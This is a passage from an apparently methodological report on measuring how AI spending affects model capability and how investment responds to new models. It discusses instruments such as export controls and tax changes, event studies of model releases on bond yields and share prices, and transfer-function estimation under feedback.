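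Exclusion is the bigger weakness. A company that cannot buy enough chips has a strong reason to find methods that need fewer of them, and those methods raise capability at any given level of compute. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) finds signs of this response. After the 2022 controls, Chinese research shifted more than American research toward compression and more efficient ways of fine-tuning and running models. Around major American policy events, Chinese developers also increased their copying of open-source language-model projects by 0.143 copies per project per week, compared with 0.012 for American developers. DeepSeek trained its V3 and R1 models on the H800, a chip that Nvidia designed to comply with the controls.

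In the worked example, if a control cuts funding by one unit and prompts efficiency gains that raise capability by 0.2, then after feedback spending falls by 1.4 and capability by 0.5. The estimate is therefore 0.36 instead of 0.5. If the efficiency gains raise capability by more than 0.5, capability rises overall while spending falls, and the estimate is negative.

*Hardware Restrictions and AI Competition*, a conference abstract from April 2026, reports that AI benchmark scores rose after successive restrictions on Nvidia chips. Scores were rising everywhere in those years, so this does not show that the restrictions helped. But a forecaster who divided the change in scores by the fall in compute would get a negative estimate and could conclude that compute makes models worse.

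Comparing Chinese developers with American ones would remove trends that both share, but the two groups are not independent. Jin and colleagues find that developers in each country make heavy use of the other's open models, so progress made with American compute also reaches Chinese companies. Another problem is that the instrument itself may respond to capability. The United States introduced the controls to slow Chinese progress in AI, and officials may tighten them when Chinese models improve.

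*Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms* (Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa, 2026) estimates how the controls affected the finances of targeted companies, using comparable companies as a control group. Work of this kind could help establish a first stage. The paper does not measure AI capability, so it cannot supply the numerator of the ratio, which is the controls' effect on capability.

### Supply interruptions and electricity costs

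An earthquake or a fire that stops a chip factory is about as unrelated to AI progress as an event can be, but its relevance as an instrument is weak. A stoppage of a few days delays some deliveries by weeks, while a circuit of the funding loop takes at least a year and a half, and developers can use older chips for longer to fill the gap. A long interruption would be more useful, but chip suppliers would have to choose which customers to serve first. If they favoured the companies with the best models, the amount of compute each company lost would depend on its capability.

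Electricity prices vary by region and month, which gives a forecaster many more observations. But these prices have little influence on AI budgets because chips cost much more than the power to run them. If electricity made up 5% of the cost of compute, a 20% rise in its price would raise that cost by only 1%.

AI progress could also raise electricity prices, because a better model can start a boom in large data centres, which increase local demand for power. The weather or a disruption to gas supplies would be a better instrument than the price itself, since neither depends on AI. Regional price differences help less than they seem to, because a developer can respond to expensive power by training the same model somewhere else.

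### Cryptocurrency demand

Miners of some cryptocurrencies use graphics processors, the type of chip that runs most AI models. When mining becomes more profitable, miners bid up the price of these chips for reasons that have little to do with AI. Wilson (2022), in *GPU Prices and Cryptocurrency Returns*, found that the resale prices of the best processors for mining ether, Ethereum's currency, rose and fell with ether's daily returns.

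Another sharp break came in September 2022, when Ethereum changed how it verifies transactions. Tom's Hardware's *Ethereum's Merge Completed Without a Hitch, GPUs Are Free* explains that the change ended mining with graphics processors on the network. ForkLog's *GPU prices in China fall sharply after The Merge* quotes a retailer whose price for the RTX 3080, a popular gaming card, fell from 8,000 yuan to 5,000.

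But leading AI developers don't train their models on gaming cards, and Nvidia sold separate processors for mining. *Exploration of Cryptocurrency Mining-Specific GPUs in AI Applications* (2025) gives Nvidia's cryptocurrency revenue in the four quarters of its 2022 financial year as $155 million, $266 million, $105 million and $24 million. Mining on this scale could have affected AI developers only slightly, through competition for factory capacity.

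In a more recent case, the effect was concentrated among cheaper chips. *The Usefulness Gap in Proof-of-Useful-Work* (2026) examines Pearl, a cryptocurrency mined with graphics processors. After efficient mining software appeared, rental prices on the marketplace vast.ai rose by about 38% for budget processors and 15% for data-centre processors. The study attributes 15 percentage points of the budget processors' increase to general demand for AI and the remaining 23 to mining. This assumes that both prices would have risen equally without mining. Prices had been stable for the previous six months, which supports the assumption but does not prove it.

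For a researcher who rents 100 hours a month, the monthly cost rose from $15 to $21. Cryptocurrency demand could therefore help measure how compute affects students and small research groups, but it is of little use for studying companies that spend billions.

### Tax changes

Tax changes act on budgets more directly than the other candidates do. From 2022, American companies had to spread their deductions for domestic research over five years, until a new law in July 2025 let them deduct the full cost immediately again. Both changes altered how much cash companies had for research.

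Companies probably responded differently. The hyperscalers make large profits, so a faster deduction is worth a lot to them, while a developer that is losing money pays little tax and gains less. A study could compare the two groups, but they also differ in their models, customers and access to lenders.

The deduction covers salaries as well as computing costs, so exclusion fails if the forecaster measures only spending on compute. Exclusion is more plausible for total research spending. Even then, each change took effect nationwide on a single date, and its effect is hard to separate from the many other AI developments in 2022 and 2025. Some American states have introduced tax exemptions for data centres at different times, but these mainly influence where companies build. A model trained in one state is equally capable in the others, so the forecaster cannot compare capability across states.

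No published study appears to have used any of these five candidates to estimate the effect of AI spending on capability. In *Estimating Idea Production*, Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) looked for an instrument in a much easier setting, the open-source chess program Stockfish, for which they had 255 measurements of efficiency and daily records of the tests its developers ran. More testing went with faster progress, but they recognised that people may have tested more when the project looked promising. They could not find an instrument that had enough data and was clearly more believable than assuming that the amount of testing was exogenous.

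### Whose spending the estimate describes

Even a valid instrument measures only the effect of the spending it changes. Suppose that 1% more compute raises capability by 0.7% at small developers and 0.3% at large ones, and that a fall in chip prices leads small developers to increase compute by 10% and large ones by 2%. If both groups count equally, the estimate is (0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 2) / 12, or about 0.63. This is close to the effect at small developers because they account for most of the increase in compute. A forecaster who applied it to a large developer would predict about twice the true gain.

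*Bridging Methodologies* (2024), a survey of work by the economists Joshua Angrist and Guido Imbens, sets out the general result that the estimate is a weighted average of the effects on those whose behaviour the instrument changed, provided that it pushed everyone in the same direction. Export controls may not satisfy that condition. Suppose a control cuts one company's compute by 10% and leads the government to support another company, whose compute rises by 5%. If the effect of compute on capability is 0.3 at the first company and 0.7 at the second, total capability rises slightly while total compute falls. The estimate is then −0.1, although more compute helps both companies.

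The estimate also depends on the period and the range of spending changes it covers. If the forecaster measures capability a year after a tax change, but the resulting data centres take two years to build, the estimate will miss most of the effect. An estimate from spending changes of 10% or 20% is weak evidence about a tenfold increase, which may run into shortages of data or power.

Within those limits, a forecaster can multiply a proposed change in spending by the estimate to get the change in capability it would cause. The estimate doesn't measure the feedback from capability to spending, because that feedback cancels out of the ratio. Measuring the investors' response of 0.8 requires a shock to capability, such as the release of an unexpectedly good model.

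## How investment responds to new models

To measure how strongly investors respond to an unexpectedly good model, a forecaster needs to know how far the model exceeded their expectations and how much they invested afterward.

### How an event study works

An event study measures how prices move around a piece of news. The analyst chooses a window, such as the day before the news to the day after, and estimates how the price would have moved without it. For a share, the estimate usually comes from earlier days:

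expected return = α + β × market return

The return is the percentage change in price, α is the share's own average drift, and β is how strongly the share follows the market. The abnormal return is the actual return minus the expected one. Suppose a share has an α of zero and a β of 1.5. If the market falls by 2% during the window and the share falls by 8%, the expected return is −3% and the abnormal return is −5%.

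A single event rarely provides strong evidence. If abnormal returns have a standard deviation of 2 percentage points a day, the standard deviation over three days is about 3.5 points, so a three-day fall of 5% could easily be chance. The average three-day return over 30 separate releases has a standard deviation of only about 0.6 points. Averaging reduces the influence of unrelated news that arrives at random, but the analyst must still assume that no unrelated news tends to arrive alongside releases.

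Prices also respond only to what investors did not already expect. Suppose a new model is 10% more capable than the last one, investors had expected 8%, and AI companies gain 0.8% in value for each 1% of unexpected capability. Their shares rise by 1.6%. Capability indices measure only the whole improvement, and dividing 1.6% by that 10% gives a response of 0.16 instead of 0.8. If investors had expected 12%, the shares would have fallen even though capability rose.

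### Bond yields around 30 releases

*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) is the most detailed event study of AI releases. It examines yields on US government bonds. A bond's yield is the annual return a buyer earns by holding it until it matures. The July 2026 version covers 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. The bonds are ordinary Treasuries with maturities of one to thirty years and inflation-protected Treasuries with maturities of two to twenty years.

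Andrews and Farboodi chose bonds because a share price mixes beliefs about a company's profits with beliefs about the whole economy. If investors expect AI to make them much richer, they have less reason to save, and interest rates should rise. A growing fear of human extinction should have the same effect.

Yields fell instead, by an average of more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks after a release. The decline began 10 to 15 trading days before the release, perhaps because some people already had access to the model. METR, for example, received GPT-4.5 a week early.

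Sixteen of the 30 release dates fall in 2025, so many of the windows overlap. Andrews and Farboodi therefore use a regression that treats each day's change in yields as the sum of the effects of nearby releases. If a day comes ten days after one release and five days before another, its expected change is α₁₀ + α₋₅. Adding up the α's across the window gives the total movement in yields. The method assumes that yields respond the same way to every release.

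To separate good news from bad, they use Metaculus, a website that combines its users' forecasts. They measure how the median forecast for the arrival of general AI changed from 15 trading days before each release to 15 after. It moved earlier around 17 releases, which they count as good news about the speed of progress, and later around 13, which they count as bad news.

Thirty events are too few for the usual statistical formulas, so the study uses two tests that remain valid in small samples. One draws 5,000 sets of random dates, with the same number in each year as the real releases, and counts how often they produce yield movements at least as large as the real dates do. The other keeps the real dates but shifts the yield series forwards or backwards by up to 199 trading days. This second test allows for one company's release hastening another's, but it excludes releases after early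 July 2025. The table gives the probability of a movement at least as large as the observed one if releases had no effect, corrected for the number of maturities tested.

| Releases | Test | 15 trading days either side | 30 trading days either side |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | Random dates | 0.039 | 0.132 |
| All | Shifted yields | 0.080 | 0.150 |
| Good news | Random dates | 0.007 | 0.040 |
| Good news | Shifted yields | 0.030 | 0.120 |
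| Bad news | Random dates | 0.976 | 0.744 |
| Bad news | Shifted yields | 1.000 | 1.000 |

For good-news releases, the evidence is fairly strong in the 31-day window and weak in the 61-day window, partly because the longer window contains about 1.4 times as much random movement. One of the release dates, 14 March 2023, came just after the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank. Leaving out any single date changes the results little, but the results lose statistical significance when certain pairs or trios are left out.

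The Metaculus forecast is this study's closest measure of surprise, but it is in years rather than units of capability. The question also requires robotic skills, which a new language model may not affect. Other news could also have moved both the forecast and the yields, since the window covers about six weeks.

In an earlier version of the paper, from September 2025, Andrews and Farboodi used 15 releases from 2023 and 2024 by five companies, including DeepSeek. Assuming a standard degree of risk aversion, they calculated that the average release had lowered expected annual consumption growth by about 0.10 percentage points. In the later version, the larger sample and the regression method reduce this to 0.049 points. Over 30 releases, that still adds up to almost 1.5 points, which they consider surprisingly large.

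### Competing explanations

It would be odd for investors to expect slower growth because AI was progressing faster. Andrews and Farboodi discuss several other explanations. Maresca suggests that AI shifts wealth towards people who own risky assets, while the households that buy safe bonds expect to become poorer. Caballero suggests that the gains go to wealthy people, who save more of their money and so push interest rates down. Kung, Lustig and Paron, in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, propose that AI progress improves the government's finances and makes its debt safer. If so, insurance against a US default should also become cheaper, but Andrews and Farboodi find no clear change in its price.

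*Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026) casts doubt on whether yields respond to capability at all. Björkegren added models with open weights, which anyone can download and modify, for a sample of 23 open and 24 closed releases. The yield on 30-year bonds fell by 0.13 to 0.18 percentage points around closed releases and rose by 0.11 to 0.15 points around open ones. The two groups combined showed almost no effect. The rise around open releases is less certain than the fall around closed ones and weakens in some of his checks.

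If capability were driving yields, stronger models should move them more. Björkegren found no meaningful difference in how yields moved between models with high and low scores in blind user comparisons, or between models near the frontier and those far behind it. He also found no difference between releases that moved the Metaculus forecast earlier and those that moved it later, which conflicts with Andrews and Farboodi's main result. The two studies use different, small samples.

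Even if the fall in yields is real, it does little to fund AI. Cutting the interest rate on $50 billion of debt by 0.1 percentage points saves $50 million a year. By comparison, Anthropic's lenders charged 2.75 percentage points more for debt without Broadcom's protection. Andrews and Farboodi also found no clear effect on the S&P 500 index of large American companies or on Nvidia, whose shares should be more sensitive to AI investment than government bonds are.

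### DeepSeek R1 and other share-price reactions

Across a wider set of companies, model releases seem to affect share prices. Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski (2026), in *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure*, measure a company's exposure to AI by how closely its share price follows growth in the use of AI models. In the five days around releases by leading developers, shares in the most exposed companies gained 1.7% relative to those in the least exposed. Adjusting for other known influences on returns reduces the gain to 0.9%, which is only marginally significant.

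The best-known reaction was a fall in share prices. On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that roughly matched OpenAI's o1 on mathematics and science at less than a tenth of the price. DeepSeek put the cost of training the underlying model at $5.6 million, excluding earlier research, while an outside estimate for GPT-4 was $79 million. Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, recounts that market prices moved mainly between 24 and 27 January, after analysts had examined the model. Nvidia's shares fell by 17%, a loss of about $600 billion in market value (Fortune, 2025). An event study covering only the three days after the release would have missed this fall.

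Investors concluded from R1 that developers would need fewer chips, so this advance in capability lowered the investment they expected. But spending did not fall, and Nvidia's revenue rose from $44 billion in the quarter ending in April 2025 to $82 billion a year later. Revenue might have grown faster without R1, but a forecaster who used Nvidia's share price as a proxy for spending would have predicted a decline.

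Taboga compares this episode with the release of Kimi K3 by another Chinese company, Moonshot AI, in July 2026. K3 was also close to the frontier, but it was priced much nearer to its leading rivals. The S&P 500 fell by 1.5% in both episodes. After K3's release, Nvidia lost only 4.6%, while Zhipu AI, a Chinese competitor, lost 35%. Taboga interprets R1 as news about the cost of AI and K3 as news about competition. If he is right, a single elasticity cannot describe how investors respond to capability, because two equally good models can have different implications for spending.

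He does not treat these figures as causal estimates. They are price changes with no expected return subtracted, and both windows fell during earnings season. The 2026 window also coincided with a broader fall in chip stocks and a renewed escalation of the US-Iran war.

### Revenue, demonstrations and expectations

Share prices affect AI budgets only indirectly, by changing how cheaply companies can raise money. Announced budgets and fundraising are more direct evidence of spending, and they suggest that investment responds to revenue, demonstrated capability and expected capability.

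| What the money responds to | Example | Usual order of events |
|---|---|---|
| Realised revenue | Alphabet's April 2026 spending plan | Model, revenue, spending |
| Demonstrated capability | Moonshot's reported share sale after K3 | Model, spending, revenue |
| Expected capability | Microsoft's October 2025 spending increase | Spending, model, revenue |

Alphabet raised its planned capital spending for 2026 by $5 billion, to between $180 billion and $190 billion, as its cloud revenue grew by 63% to $20 billion a quarter. According to Fortune (2026), its finance chief cited both revenue and a backlog of orders, which stood at $462 billion in the cloud business. The backlog partly reflects expectations, since Alphabet has yet to deliver those services.

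Moonshot's fundraising is closer to a response to demonstrated capability. Within days of K3's release, the company was reportedly seeking to sell shares in Hong Kong at a valuation of about $30 billion, 100 times its annual recurring revenue in June. K3 had not yet had time to bring in much revenue. But Moonshot may have planned the sale before the release.

In October 2025, Microsoft's chief executive justified higher spending by citing the size of the opportunity ahead (Fortune, 2025). Five months later, S&P Global's *Hyperscaler earnings quarterly* (2026) noted that analysts still could not connect AI investment to appreciable returns, even though demand exceeded capacity. AI developers depend on expectations even more than the hyperscalers do. Cunningham and colleagues observe that outside investment pays for most of the developers' spending and reflects investors' expectations more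 than it reflects current revenue.

Managers and shareholders can also disagree about the right response. In July 2026 Alphabet reported a record quarterly profit and raised its spending plan by another $15 billion. Its shares fell by more than 7%, according to The Daily Upside's *Meta, Microsoft and Amazon Test Limits of Investor Appetite for AI Spending*.

An event study would have trouble linking changes in these budgets to particular models, because large technology companies usually revise their plans once a quarter, when they report results. Andrews and Farboodi's sample has 16 release dates in 2025, or about four for each revision.

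### Inferring beliefs from spending

Spending can also be evidence of what companies believe about AI. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) calculates how much more productive AI would have to become to justify the capital spending of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle. The five companies spent $155 billion in 2022. Their total for 2024 through 2027 is $2,452 billion, which includes company forecasts for 2026 and the paper's estimates for 2027.

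In their model, the output of the AI sector depends on its productivity z and its capital K:

output = z^(1−α) × K^α

Here α is capital's share, set at one third. Productivity normally stays constant but occasionally jumps, an event called a rare boom. Companies invest until one more dollar of capital just covers its cost, which makes their desired capital proportional to productivity. If productivity jumps by a factor of B, desired capital does too.

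They assume that a quarter of the capital wears out each year. The $155 billion spent in 2022 would then just maintain a stock of $620 billion, and total investment over the four years would be:

620 × (0.25 + (B − 1) + 3 × 0.25 × B)

The first term replaces worn-out capital in the first year, the second expands the stock, and the third maintains the larger stock for three more years. Setting the total equal to $2,452 billion gives a B of about 2.7. The investment would lose money unless AI productivity had risen to about 2.7 times its former level, so companies must believe that it has.

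Wachter and Wachter acknowledge that this belief could be wrong, as similar beliefs were in earlier technology bubbles. Each company might also be spending as if it will win a market they cannot all win. When they apply the formula to each company separately, B ranges from 2.0 for Amazon to 6.1 for Oracle.

The model assumes that companies want 1% more capital when productivity rises by 1%, and the calculation uses this assumption to work out productivity. It therefore cannot also measure the feedback from capability to spending. Productivity in the model is also different from an ECI score or a time horizon.

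In the model, a change in expectations alone can sharply raise the amount of capital companies want. Wachter and Wachter assume that in 2028 companies begin to see a 50% chance of another boom the following year. Desired capital immediately rises 78%, from $1,669 billion to $2,966 billion, although productivity has not changed. They also assume that nobody anticipates this shift before 2028, which they admit is unrealistic. If companies had already seen a 50% chance of another equally large jump in each year from 2024 to 2027, the same spending would imply a B of only about 1.9.

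### When spending comes before capability

Investment can rise before the capability gains it responds to, because investors anticipate them. Suppose that researchers at an AI company discover a better training method this year that will improve the models released next year. Investors hear about it and provide money now. In the data, spending rises before capability does, even though the discovery caused both increases.

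The worked example needs only a small change to include this. Let u be a discovery that investors know about in year t but that affects released models a year later:

Cₜ₊₁ = 0.5 × Sₜ + uₜ

Sₜ = 0.8 × (expected Cₜ₊₁) + vₜ

Solving these equations gives the same expression for spending as before, (0.8u + v) / 0.6. Regressing capability on the previous year's spending therefore gives a slope of 0.79, as it did when both variables responded within the same year. If spending had no effect on capability, the slope would still be 0.49.

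The evidence on whether capability affects spending looks just as misleading. Investors in this example respond only to capability and the funding shock v. But if each year's shocks are new, this year's spending is unrelated to the capability of any model released so far. A forecaster who inferred causes from timing, as tests of Granger causality do, would therefore conclude that spending drives capability and that investors ignore capability.

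AI companies have good reasons to spend before a model is released. They must order large data centres for models that do not exist yet, and they know about finished models before the public does.

Event studies have this problem too, because they capture only the news that arrives within the window. In Borri and colleagues' data, the most AI-exposed companies outperformed the least exposed by an average of 0.60% a week. Outside the weeks of leading developers' releases, the difference was still 0.34%. Investors therefore seem to learn much of what they know about AI between releases.

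No published study appears to measure how much extra spending a given gain in capability causes. The event studies measure bond yields and share prices, and Wachter and Wachter assume the response. Cunningham and colleagues model the whole loop, including the effect of capability on a developer's budget, but they say researchers still lack data on how financing costs respond to capability.

Comparing growth rates does not show how much investment rises in response to a more capable model. OpenAI's compute spending has been tripling each year while the best ECI score has risen by about 14 points a year, or 8% more spending per point. But that ratio also includes the effect of spending on capability and everything else that has made both grow.

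A better estimate would require forecasts of each model's score, made before its release, and a record of the money investors committed afterwards. Even then, a company might time a release to help with a fundraising round it had already planned. The estimate would then attribute to the model money that investors would have committed anyway.

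## Transfer functions

Money spent on AI takes time to improve models, so a forecaster needs to know how quickly capability responds as well as how much. A transfer function is an equation for the delayed response of an output series to an input series. The statisticians George Box and Gwilym Jenkins developed the usual form. With spending S as the input and capability C as the output, both quarterly, in logs and as deviations from trend, an invented example is:

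Cₜ = Rₜ + Nₜ

Rₜ = 0.6 × Rₜ₋₁ + 0.2 × Sₜ₋₂

Nₜ = φ × Nₜ₋₁ + εₜ

R is the part of capability that comes from spending. N is the noise, which covers everything else, such as better algorithms. N is autocorrelated with persistence φ, so each value tends to resemble the one before. Spending has no effect for two quarters, then an effect of 0.2, which shrinks to 0.6 of its previous size each quarter.

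| Quarters after the rise in spending | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of a one-unit rise that lasts one quarter | 0 | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0 |
| Effect of a permanent one-unit rise | 0 | 0.20 | 0.32 | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.46 | 0.50 |

The second row is the running total of the first. It approaches 0.2 / (1 − 0.6) = 0.5, the true effect in the worked example. *Transfer Function Models* (Gu, 2024) calls this limit the steady-state gain.

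The equation describes the whole response with three numbers: the delay, the first effect and the decay. A regression with a separate coefficient for each of the last eight quarters of spending would use up much of a 28-quarter record.

### Fitting one, step by step

The textbook example is a gas furnace. The input is the methane flow rate, and the output is the carbon dioxide concentration in the exhaust, both recorded every nine seconds for 296 readings. *From the help desk* (McDowell, 2002) works through the example in full.

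The analyst first removes trends, usually by differencing both series. This does not change the transfer function, because changes in capability respond to changes in spending with the same delay, initial effect and decay. McDowell judged that the furnace data needed no differencing, but the result of one unit-root test on the output reversed when he added two lags. Such tests are likely to be less useful to a forecaster with only 28 quarters of data.

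The next step is to model the input alone. McDowell predicted the methane rate from its previous three values and kept the errors, which are the unpredictable part of the input. He then applied the same formula to the output. This double filtering, called prewhitening, removes the false correlations that arise when an input is persistent, as most are. Suppose that half of each quarter's deviation in spending growth carries over to the next quarter. Without filtering, capability growth in the invented example would be half as correlated with spending growth one quarter earlier as with spending growth two quarters earlier, even though the true effect at a delay of one quarter is zero.

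The cross-correlations of the filtered series now show the response. At each delay k:

effect after k periods = correlation at delay k × (standard deviation of filtered output / standard deviation of filtered input)

If the two series are unrelated, a correlation should stay within about 2 / √n of zero, which is 0.116 for 296 readings. McDowell's correlations were 0.00, 0.06 and −0.03 at delays of zero, one and two readings. They were −0.28, −0.32, −0.44, −0.26 and −0.17 at delays of three to seven readings, and −0.03 at eight. He concluded that the delay was three readings, or 27 seconds, and the response was spread over five. Gu summarises the later part of the response with a decay of 0.61, using the same data.

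The analyst estimates the equation properly only after that, and the noise model makes a large difference to the estimates. McDowell first fitted the five effects without a noise model. One effect had the wrong sign, and another had a standard error of 0.70. When he let the noise depend on its two previous values, all five effects were negative and that standard error fell to 0.07.

The last step is to check that the final errors are unrelated to their own past and to the filtered input. If they are related to their own past, the noise model is probably wrong. If they are related to the filtered input, the delay or the shape of the response is probably wrong.

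### How many quarters it takes to find the delay

The furnace produced its 296 readings in about 44 minutes. The same number of quarters would take 74 years.

To see how many quarters of data a forecaster needs, suppose that quarterly changes in spending are unpredictable with a variance of 1, and that the noise in capability is a random walk whose shocks also have a variance of 1. Assume for now that spending does not respond to capability. In the invented example, the correlation between changes in spending and changes in capability two quarters later is 0.19. With 28 quarters of data, the band is 0.38 either side of zero, so a forecaster would usually miss the true delay. The band narrows to 0.19 only after 106 quarters.

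Comparing complete models is more efficient than looking at one correlation at a time. Let one model have a delay of two quarters and the other a delay of four, and choose whichever fits better. The variance of the difference between their predictions, divided by the variance of the noise shocks, determines how often the choice is right. If the forecaster somehow knows the first effect and the decay, the ratio is 0.08, and the approximate number of quarters needed to choose correctly 95% of the time is:

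n = (2 × 1.645)² / 0.08 = 135

| What the forecaster knows in advance | True delay | Quarters needed |
|---|---|---|
| First effect and decay | Two or four quarters | 135 |
| Neither | Two quarters | about 200 |
| Neither | Four quarters | about 280 |

With 28 quarters of data and the first effect and decay known, the better-fitting model is the correct one about 77% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The forecaster needs more data when the first effect and decay must also be estimated, because a model with the wrong delay can partly make up for it with a different decay.

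Larger funding shocks would lower the figures in the table. If their standard deviation were twice that of the capability shocks, each figure would fall by three quarters, and the first would be 34. But AI data are probably worse than the example. With an elasticity of 0.5 and 5 ECI points per doubling of the time horizon, a 10% surprise in spending would eventually add about 0.3 points to the index, while measurement error alone has a standard deviation of about 2.1 points in quarterly changes.

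AI spending also has no single delay, since rented chips are available almost at once and a new data centre takes years. A forecaster could give each kind of spending its own transfer function, but the two kinds tend to rise together. SAS's *Identifying Transfer Function Models*, part of a manual for statistical software, warns that the cross-correlations can mislead when inputs are correlated. Construction times are therefore a better guide to the delay than the capability series.

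### One-off events

Box and Tiao's *Intervention Analysis with Applications to Economic and Environmental Problems* (1975) adapts the transfer function to a single event with a known date. The analyst defines the input series, which is 0 before the event and 1 afterwards for a permanent change, or 1 only during the event for a temporary one. As before, the response can have a delay and a decay, and the noise has its own model. Box and Tiao applied the method to smog in Los Angeles and to the American consumer price index.

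Studies of AI's effects have often used a method closely related to transfer functions. *Navigating the Changing Landscape of Online Knowledge Consumption and Production* (2026) uses weekly activity on Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions, to estimate the trend before ChatGPT's release, the jump at the release and the change in trend afterwards. The release is the input, and activity on the site is the output. The nearest equivalent with capability as the output is Epoch AI's use of separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models, which also allows for a jump and a change of slope.

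How much we can learn from an event depends largely on the noise model. If the noise is a random walk, only the last capability level before the event helps predict later levels. An immediate jump then has to be estimated from the change in a single quarter, however long the record. With a gradual response that decays at a known 0.6, the standard error of the eventual effect is twice the standard deviation of a quarterly capability shock. In the example, a permanent change in spending would have to be about eight times as large as a typical quarterly shock for its effect on capability to be twice that standard error.

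The date of the event must also be unrelated to the noise. ChatGPT's developers did not choose its release date based on activity on Stack Overflow. But Anthropic's $50 billion infrastructure plan would not meet this condition if a forecaster treated it as an intervention, since investors agreed to it partly because the models were improving.

### When the output drives the input

The whole Box–Jenkins procedure relies on the same assumption, that the input (here, spending) is independent of the noise. The covariance between capability and earlier spending is the sum of the response to spending and any covariance between earlier spending and today's noise. Gu uses the assumption to drop the second part. If there is feedback and the noise is persistent, the assumption fails and the cross-correlations no longer measure the response.

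SAS recommends looking at negative delays, where the output comes before the input, because large correlations there are evidence of feedback. The furnace data pass this check, since only one of McDowell's 20 correlations at negative delays falls outside the band, and only slightly. SAS also says that its transfer-function procedure cannot handle feedback and directs users to models of several series at once.

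Passing the check would be weak evidence against feedback in AI. With only a few dozen quarters of data, the confidence band is so wide that real feedback could fall within it. Also, if investors act on a discovery before the resulting model is released, their spending comes before the recorded gain in capability, so the feedback appears at positive delays and looks like an effect of spending.

Control engineers faced this problem in factories, where a regulator adjusts the input whenever the output drifts. They call such a system closed-loop, and a system without this feedback open-loop. Box and MacGregor (1974) warned in *The Analysis of Closed-Loop Dynamic-Stochastic Systems* that applying standard open-loop procedures to closed-loop data could produce incorrect models.

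In the extreme case, the output (capability, C) alone determines the input (spending, S). Suppose investors follow the rule S = 0.8 × C exactly, with no funding shocks. Every observation then lies on the line C = 1.25 × S, and an analyst who estimates the effect of spending from correlations will report 1 / 0.8 = 1.25. The estimate is 1.25 whether the true effect is 0.5 or zero, because the data reflect only the inverse of the investors' rule. *Identification of Processes in Closed Loop* (Gustavsson, Ljung and Söderström, 1976) gives the general result that methods that do not require causes to precede their effects return the inverse of the feedback. With funding shocks as large as those in the worked example, the estimate falls to the 0.79 found there.

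Requiring causes to come first prevents the inverse but may not leave a unique answer. Shorten the delay to one quarter and let the noise decay at the same 0.6, so that the transfer function becomes a single equation:

Cₜ = 0.6 × Cₜ₋₁ + 0.2 × Sₜ₋₁ + eₜ

If spending is always 0.8 × C, this reduces to Cₜ = 0.76 × Cₜ₋₁ + eₜ. Any pair of coefficients that satisfies persistence + 0.8 × effect = 0.76 gives the same predictions.

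| Persistence of capability | Effect of spending after one quarter | Eventual effect of a permanent rise |
|---|---|---|
| 0.76 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| 0.36 | 0.50 | 0.78 |

No amount of data can distinguish between these rows. Knowing the persistence would help, but knowing the 0.8 does not, as Gustavsson and colleagues point out.

A longer delay can also help. If spending takes two quarters to affect capability, capability from two quarters ago affects today's capability only through spending. Regressing capability on its last two values then gives coefficients of 0.6 and 0.16, and dividing 0.16 by 0.8 recovers the effect of 0.2. But this assumes that older capability has no direct effect. Gustavsson and colleagues show that the data cannot confirm such an assumption, because a model with extra terms can produce exactly the same series.

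### What the remedies require

The most dependable remedy is variation in the input that the output does not cause. In a factory, an engineer can create it by adding small random changes to the regulator's settings. The funding shocks v provide it for AI spending, and unlike an instrument, they do not have to be recorded separately if the rest of the model is right. However, they must be large for the estimate to be precise. In the one-quarter equation, if the funding shocks have a variance of 1, the standard error of the effect is about 1 / √n. With 28 quarters, the standard error is 0.19, almost as large as the effect of 0.2. If the standard deviation of the shocks were half as large, the standard error would be 0.38.

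A change in the feedback rule can substitute for outside shocks. Pelckmans (2010), in *System Identification, Lecture 8*, shows that two different rules are enough in the one-quarter equation. Suppose investors become more cautious halfway through the record and their response falls from 0.8 to 0.4. The persistence of capability in the data falls from 0.76 to 0.68, which gives two equations:

persistence + 0.8 × effect = 0.76

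persistence + 0.4 × effect = 0.68

Only a persistence of 0.6 and an effect of 0.2 satisfy both conditions. Investors' attitudes to AI have probably changed in this way since 2023. However, the method works only if the technology stays the same while the rule changes, and reasoning models arrived in the middle of the record.

With enough outside variation, a forecaster can ignore the feedback and fit the equation directly, provided the noise model is correct. Enqvist's *Modeling and Learning for Dynamical Systems* demonstrates this with 10,000 simulated readings from a closed loop. Even with that much data, treating the noise as unrelated from one reading to the next gives the wrong response, and using the correct form of noise fixes the error. Persistent shocks caused the same failure in the earlier example of delayed feedback.

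An analyst who does not know the form of the noise can use a very flexible model instead. Enqvist's model includes 50 past outputs and 100 past inputs, too many to estimate from 28 quarters of data. The direct method also requires a delay somewhere in the loop and shocks that nobody anticipates. The delay is plausible in quarterly data, since new spending rarely improves a released model within three months. The second condition is doubtful, because investors often anticipate research advances.

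Another approach starts from an outside influence on spending that the analyst has measured, and estimates its total effect on capability with the feedback included. The analyst then subtracts the feedback, which requires knowing the investors' rule. In the worked example, a funding shock of one unit raises capability by 0.83, and the effect of spending is:

0.83 / (1 + 0.8 × 0.83) = 0.5

If the forecaster believed investors' response was 0.4, the answer would be 0.63. Nobody has measured AI investors' response, whereas a factory's engineers know how their regulator works.

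Joint estimation, which treats spending and capability as two outputs of a single system, does not need that knowledge. Gustavsson and colleagues consider this approach natural for economic data, where the analyst cannot alter the feedback. If the analyst measures an outside influence, joint estimation can work the same way as two-stage least squares. Enqvist notes that a simple noise model is then enough, but that the estimates are usually less precise. Without a measured influence, joint estimation leads to vector autoregressions, which need their own assumptions to separate the effect of spending on capability from the effect of capability on spending.

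### Published work on AI

No published study appears to have fitted a transfer function from AI spending to AI capability. The closest attempts model an output other than capability or use far too little data.

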